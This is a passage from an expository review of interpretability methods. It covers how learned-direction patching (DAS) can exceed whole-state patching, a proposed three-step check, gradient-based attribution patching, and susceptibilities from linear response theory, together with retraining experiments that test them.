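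Much of the excess inside the network comes from changes in attention. The learned direction can make the final position attend more to the patched site, even when copying the whole state leaves that attention almost unchanged. Repeating the patches with all later attention weights fixed at their values from the base run removed 58% of the excess of DAS across all sites, but only 10% of the whole-state effect.

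Changing the target had the same consequence as at the readout. Training DAS with a squared error aimed at $G$ kept its effect close to $G$. Aiming the same loss at $T$ made the effect exceed $G$ by a median of 0.09 times $T$, because a single site normally produces only part of the total effect.

### Published scores compared with the whole state

CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark by Arora and colleagues, ranks methods on 29 grammar tasks by how far their patches move the log odds of the answer. DAS ranks first, scoring a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as whole-state patching, depending on the model.

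Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the benchmark's code passes the base and source token positions in the wrong order, which affects 19 tasks. After they corrected this, the scores of simpler methods, such as probes and the difference between class averages, rose nearly to that of whole-state patching on those tasks, while DAS still scored higher. They also measured the effect of whole-state patching at the sites where DAS scored best. DAS kept its entire lead there, so the lead did not come from finding a better location.

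Other published results held up better. CausalGym explains one of its tasks by a path that follows the sites where whole-state patching has its largest effects, at least in the one model the researchers checked. Tigges and colleagues had reported a score of 109.8% for a sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b, patched at every position of a layer, where patching the whole state gives exactly 100%. When the researchers retested the direction, it scored 114.7%, but the 95% range ran from 85.0% to 137.4%, so its score may not exceed that of the whole state.

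Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can show that an effect exceeds $T$ only if whole-state patching gets some answers wrong. At the readout, DAS with cross-entropy had an effect larger than $T$ in 1,103 cases, and it was significantly more accurate than whole-state patching in 555 of them. In another 317, both methods got every pair right, so their accuracy was equal even though DAS moved the output further.

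### A three-step check and its limit

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting a learned effect $e$ together with the whole-state effect at the same site. A site may have an effect only in combination with another, so they define $G^*$ as the larger of two quantities: the effect of copying the site alone, and the effect the site adds when the researcher also copies one other part of the sentence at that layer. The check has three steps.

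1. Measure $G^*$ and its margin of error. At the readout or for a complete layer, $G^*$ equals $T$.
2. Report the ratio $e/G^*$. If it is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training loss and not to the site.
3. If $e$ is reliably above 0 but $G^*$ is not, do not count $e$ as evidence that the model uses the site.

They also repeat the patch with fixed attention in every case. The table shows four results for DAS in Qwen2.5-0.5B as multiples of $T$. The first three are from the film review, and the last is from a prompt that ends "and I felt very".

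| Site | $e$ | $G^*$ | $e$ with fixed attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | 0.43 |

Every effect except the first is larger than what the model itself produces at the site. The last row looks like the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described. However, $G^*$ would miss an effect that depends on three or more parts of the sentence together, so the model may use the site even when $G^*$ is near 0.

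A ratio of 1 doesn't show which variable the direction carries. In the example with $w = (3, -1)$ and $\Delta = (1, 1)$, patches along $\Delta$ and $w$ both have an effect of 2, the same as patching the whole state, although the two directions are 63 degrees apart. As with the recovery score, if the prompts differ in both number and spelling, a direction for either one could match the effect of patching the whole state.

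Tanyel and Ayvaz's check can pass a direction that other researchers consider an illusion. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, whose hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$, the direction they call illusory has exactly the same effect as the whole state. But in GPT-2, the residual-stream direction they consider genuine has a larger effect than the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that their check measures only the size of an effect.

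### Predicting a patch from a gradient

Whole-state patching needs a separate run for every site. Attribution patching replaces these runs by an estimate from the gradient at the base activation:

$$\text{estimated effect} = w_{\text{base}} \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

One backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients in training, gives $w_{\text{base}}$ at every site, so a researcher can quickly screen a whole network and patch only the sites with large estimates.

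The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same from the base activation to the source activation. Attention often violates this assumption. Suppose a head puts 1% of its attention on a word, and the patch raises the word's attention score by 4.6 while the other scores stay the same. The attention on the word then rises to about 50%. But at the start, it rises by 0.99 percentage points per unit of score, so the estimated increase is 4.6 percentage points, while the actual increase is about 49. Kramár and colleagues described this weakness of attribution patching in 2024.

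The approximation works much better at the readout, where only a normalisation step and the output matrix remain. Tanyel and Ayvaz used the gradient halfway between the two activations, and their median error was 0.05 to 3.8% of the total effect, depending on the model. Many of their test sets contain every pair twice, with base and source exchanged, so the average estimate uses the gradients at both ends of the path. They predicted from calculus that its error would be about twice that of the midpoint estimate and have the opposite sign. The signs were opposite in 880 of 882 cases.

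If the estimate matches the patch, the output changes at a nearly constant rate between the two activations, so their agreement is a test of linearity. This is useful because a large interaction between sites, which researchers can measure with the four-point test, requires the output to curve somewhere. But the estimate and the patch come from the same network, and neither depends on what the activation represents. For a small enough change, they agree in any network with a smooth output, including one with random weights.

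### Susceptibilities

In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply linear response theory to language models. They change the training data instead of an activation, and calculate the response from random variations in the model's weights.

They begin with a trained model with weights $w^*$ and define a probability distribution over nearby weights:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\big(-n\beta L(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\big).$$

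Here $w$ stands for the weights, no longer for a gradient. $L(w)$ is the average loss on the training data, $n\beta$ determines how strongly a higher loss reduces the probability, and $\gamma$ keeps the samples near $w^*$. Next, they imagine replacing a small share $h$ of the training data with data of another kind, such as computer code or a single word in a particular context. If $L'$ is the loss on the new data, the loss on the mixture is $L + h\,\Delta L$, with $\Delta L = L' - L$. The susceptibility of a quantity $\phi(w)$ is the resulting change in its average, per unit of $h$ and divided by $n\beta$:

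$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\left.\frac{\partial \langle\phi\rangle_h}{\partial h}\right|_{h=0} = -\operatorname{Cov}(\phi, \Delta L).$$

The covariance is taken over the original distribution, so estimating it doesn't require training on the new data. The formula holds because adding the new data multiplies the probability of each setting of the weights by $\exp(-n\beta h\,\Delta L)$, before rescaling. Settings that do well on the new data become more probable, so the average of $\phi$ moves towards its values at those settings.

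For example, suppose there are only two equally likely settings, one with $\phi = 0.1$ and $\Delta L = 0.3$, and the other with $\phi = 0.3$ and $\Delta L = -0.1$. The covariance is −0.02, so $\chi = 0.02$. With $n\beta = 10$ and $h = 0.01$, the average of $\phi$ should rise by $10 \times 0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.002$. Calculating the new probabilities directly gives 49% and 51%, which raises the average from 0.200 to 0.202, as predicted.

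Baker and colleagues choose $\phi$ to describe one component of the model, usually an attention head. They vary only that component's weights and measure how much the loss rises above its value at $w^*$. After they subtract the head's average susceptibility over all words, a negative susceptibility for a word means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make that word less likely, so the head probably helps to predict it. A positive value suggests that the head suppresses the word.

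### What the susceptibilities revealed

Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for the 16 heads of a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and looked for the main patterns of variation. The largest pattern was almost the same for all heads and mostly separated the starts of words from their ends. It explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second.

The second pattern explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, from all other heads. Earlier ablation experiments had identified the same heads. The separation appeared in all four models the researchers trained from different starting points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A third pattern matched the heads for closing brackets, but less clearly.

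*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Pythia-14M and 780,000 examples of words in context. An automatic procedure found 510 clusters of examples with similar susceptibilities. Some clusters separate different uses of the same symbol, such as an asterisk for multiplication and one for italics. Others group different words with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would".

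Of the 510 clusters, 259 matched a feature from sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into this rate, partly because an autoencoder can assign several features to an example that belongs to only one cluster. The clusters also stayed more compact than random groups in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. This suggests that the clusters reflect patterns in text to which many models respond, but it does not show what variable any of these models computes in response.

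### Differences from linear response theory for the climate

The formula for susceptibilities uses the same reweighting argument as the fluctuation-dissipation relation for the climate. In both cases, researchers use fluctuations in the unperturbed system to predict its response to a small change. The table compares the other elements.

| | Climate | Susceptibilities |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | A variable or an external forcing, such as heating | The mixture of training data |
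| What fluctuates | The state of the system over time | The weights, across random samples |
| Source of the fluctuations | The system's own dynamics | A distribution that the researcher defines |
| Response | A change in averages that develops over time | A change in an average, with no time course |
| Main practical difficulty | Estimating an unknown probability density | Drawing representative samples of the weights |
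| Independent comparison | Observations or a physics-based model | None |

The last row matters most here. No external system determines how an attention head's loss should change when the training data contains more computer code. The covariance formula holds for any smooth loss, whether or not the model has learned anything. If two ways of calculating a susceptibility agree, that confirms the calculation but doesn't show whether the researcher has named the head's function correctly.

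Sampling can also fail. In *Structural Inference*, Baker and colleagues call sample quality their main limitation and note that the effect of the sampling settings is poorly understood. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports that the standard sampler moved the weights far outside the intended neighbourhood. It therefore treats the results as responses to large changes, for which a first-order formula may not hold.

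### Retraining as a check

The closest substitute for an external comparison is to change the data and train the model again. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, did this with the 3-million-parameter transformer. They selected the words that the susceptibilities linked most strongly to the induction circuit and multiplied their weight in training by 0, 2 or 4. Setting the weight to 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, and increasing it made the heads form sooner. The result agrees with the prediction, but many of these words complete repeated sequences, so one could have guessed it without the theory.

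Wang and Murfet's second experiment was less predictable. Transformers learned to judge strings of parentheses from examples that two rules explain equally well. One rule checks whether the parentheses are correctly nested, and the other checks only whether there are as many opening as closing parentheses. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to choose additional examples that should favour one rule, then trained 100 models on each set.

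New strings that the two rules classify differently showed which rule a model had learned. With the original data, the models classified an average of 31% of these strings by the nesting rule. One set of additions lowered this share to 0.4% and the other raised it to 50%, both as intended. The second set was predicted to work by making the counting rule more complex, as measured by how tightly the loss constrains the weights, but it made both solutions simpler, especially the nesting rule. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a first-order prediction.

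The largest test so far used a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. A reward model scores answers to help train a language model, and many reward models prefer long, heavily formatted answers. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reweighted 74,508 training examples to reduce this preference. As intended, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when the better answer had the plainer style, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when it had the more elaborate one. But the researchers had tried several targets and strengths and chosen one that worked well, and the reweighting was so strong that they reversed the preferred answer in about 5% of the examples. The experiment shows that susceptibilities can guide useful changes to the data, but it does not test whether they predict the size of a small response.

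Retraining also differs from the calculation because the formula describes weights near those of one trained model, while a new training run can end elsewhere. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, notes that the framework does not address whether a response is reproducible when training continues. Truong tested this by briefly tripling the weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero, in a small transformer that learns modular addition. After 500 steps, responses varied much less between repeated continuations from the same checkpoint than between checkpoints. Responses can therefore be reliable properties of a network, at least in this simple case, but the experiment does not show what causes them.

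Using data from a physical system does not solve the problem either. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, trained a transformer on grids in which a connected path of occupied squares runs from bottom to top. A known parameter controls how densely the squares fill the grid. The susceptibilities suggested that sparser grids make it easier to learn about the paths, and models retrained on more of these grids did learn to produce connected paths sooner. Physics defines the parameter but does not predict how much a transformer's loss should respond to it. Retraining was again the only check, and it confirmed the direction of the response but did not test its size.
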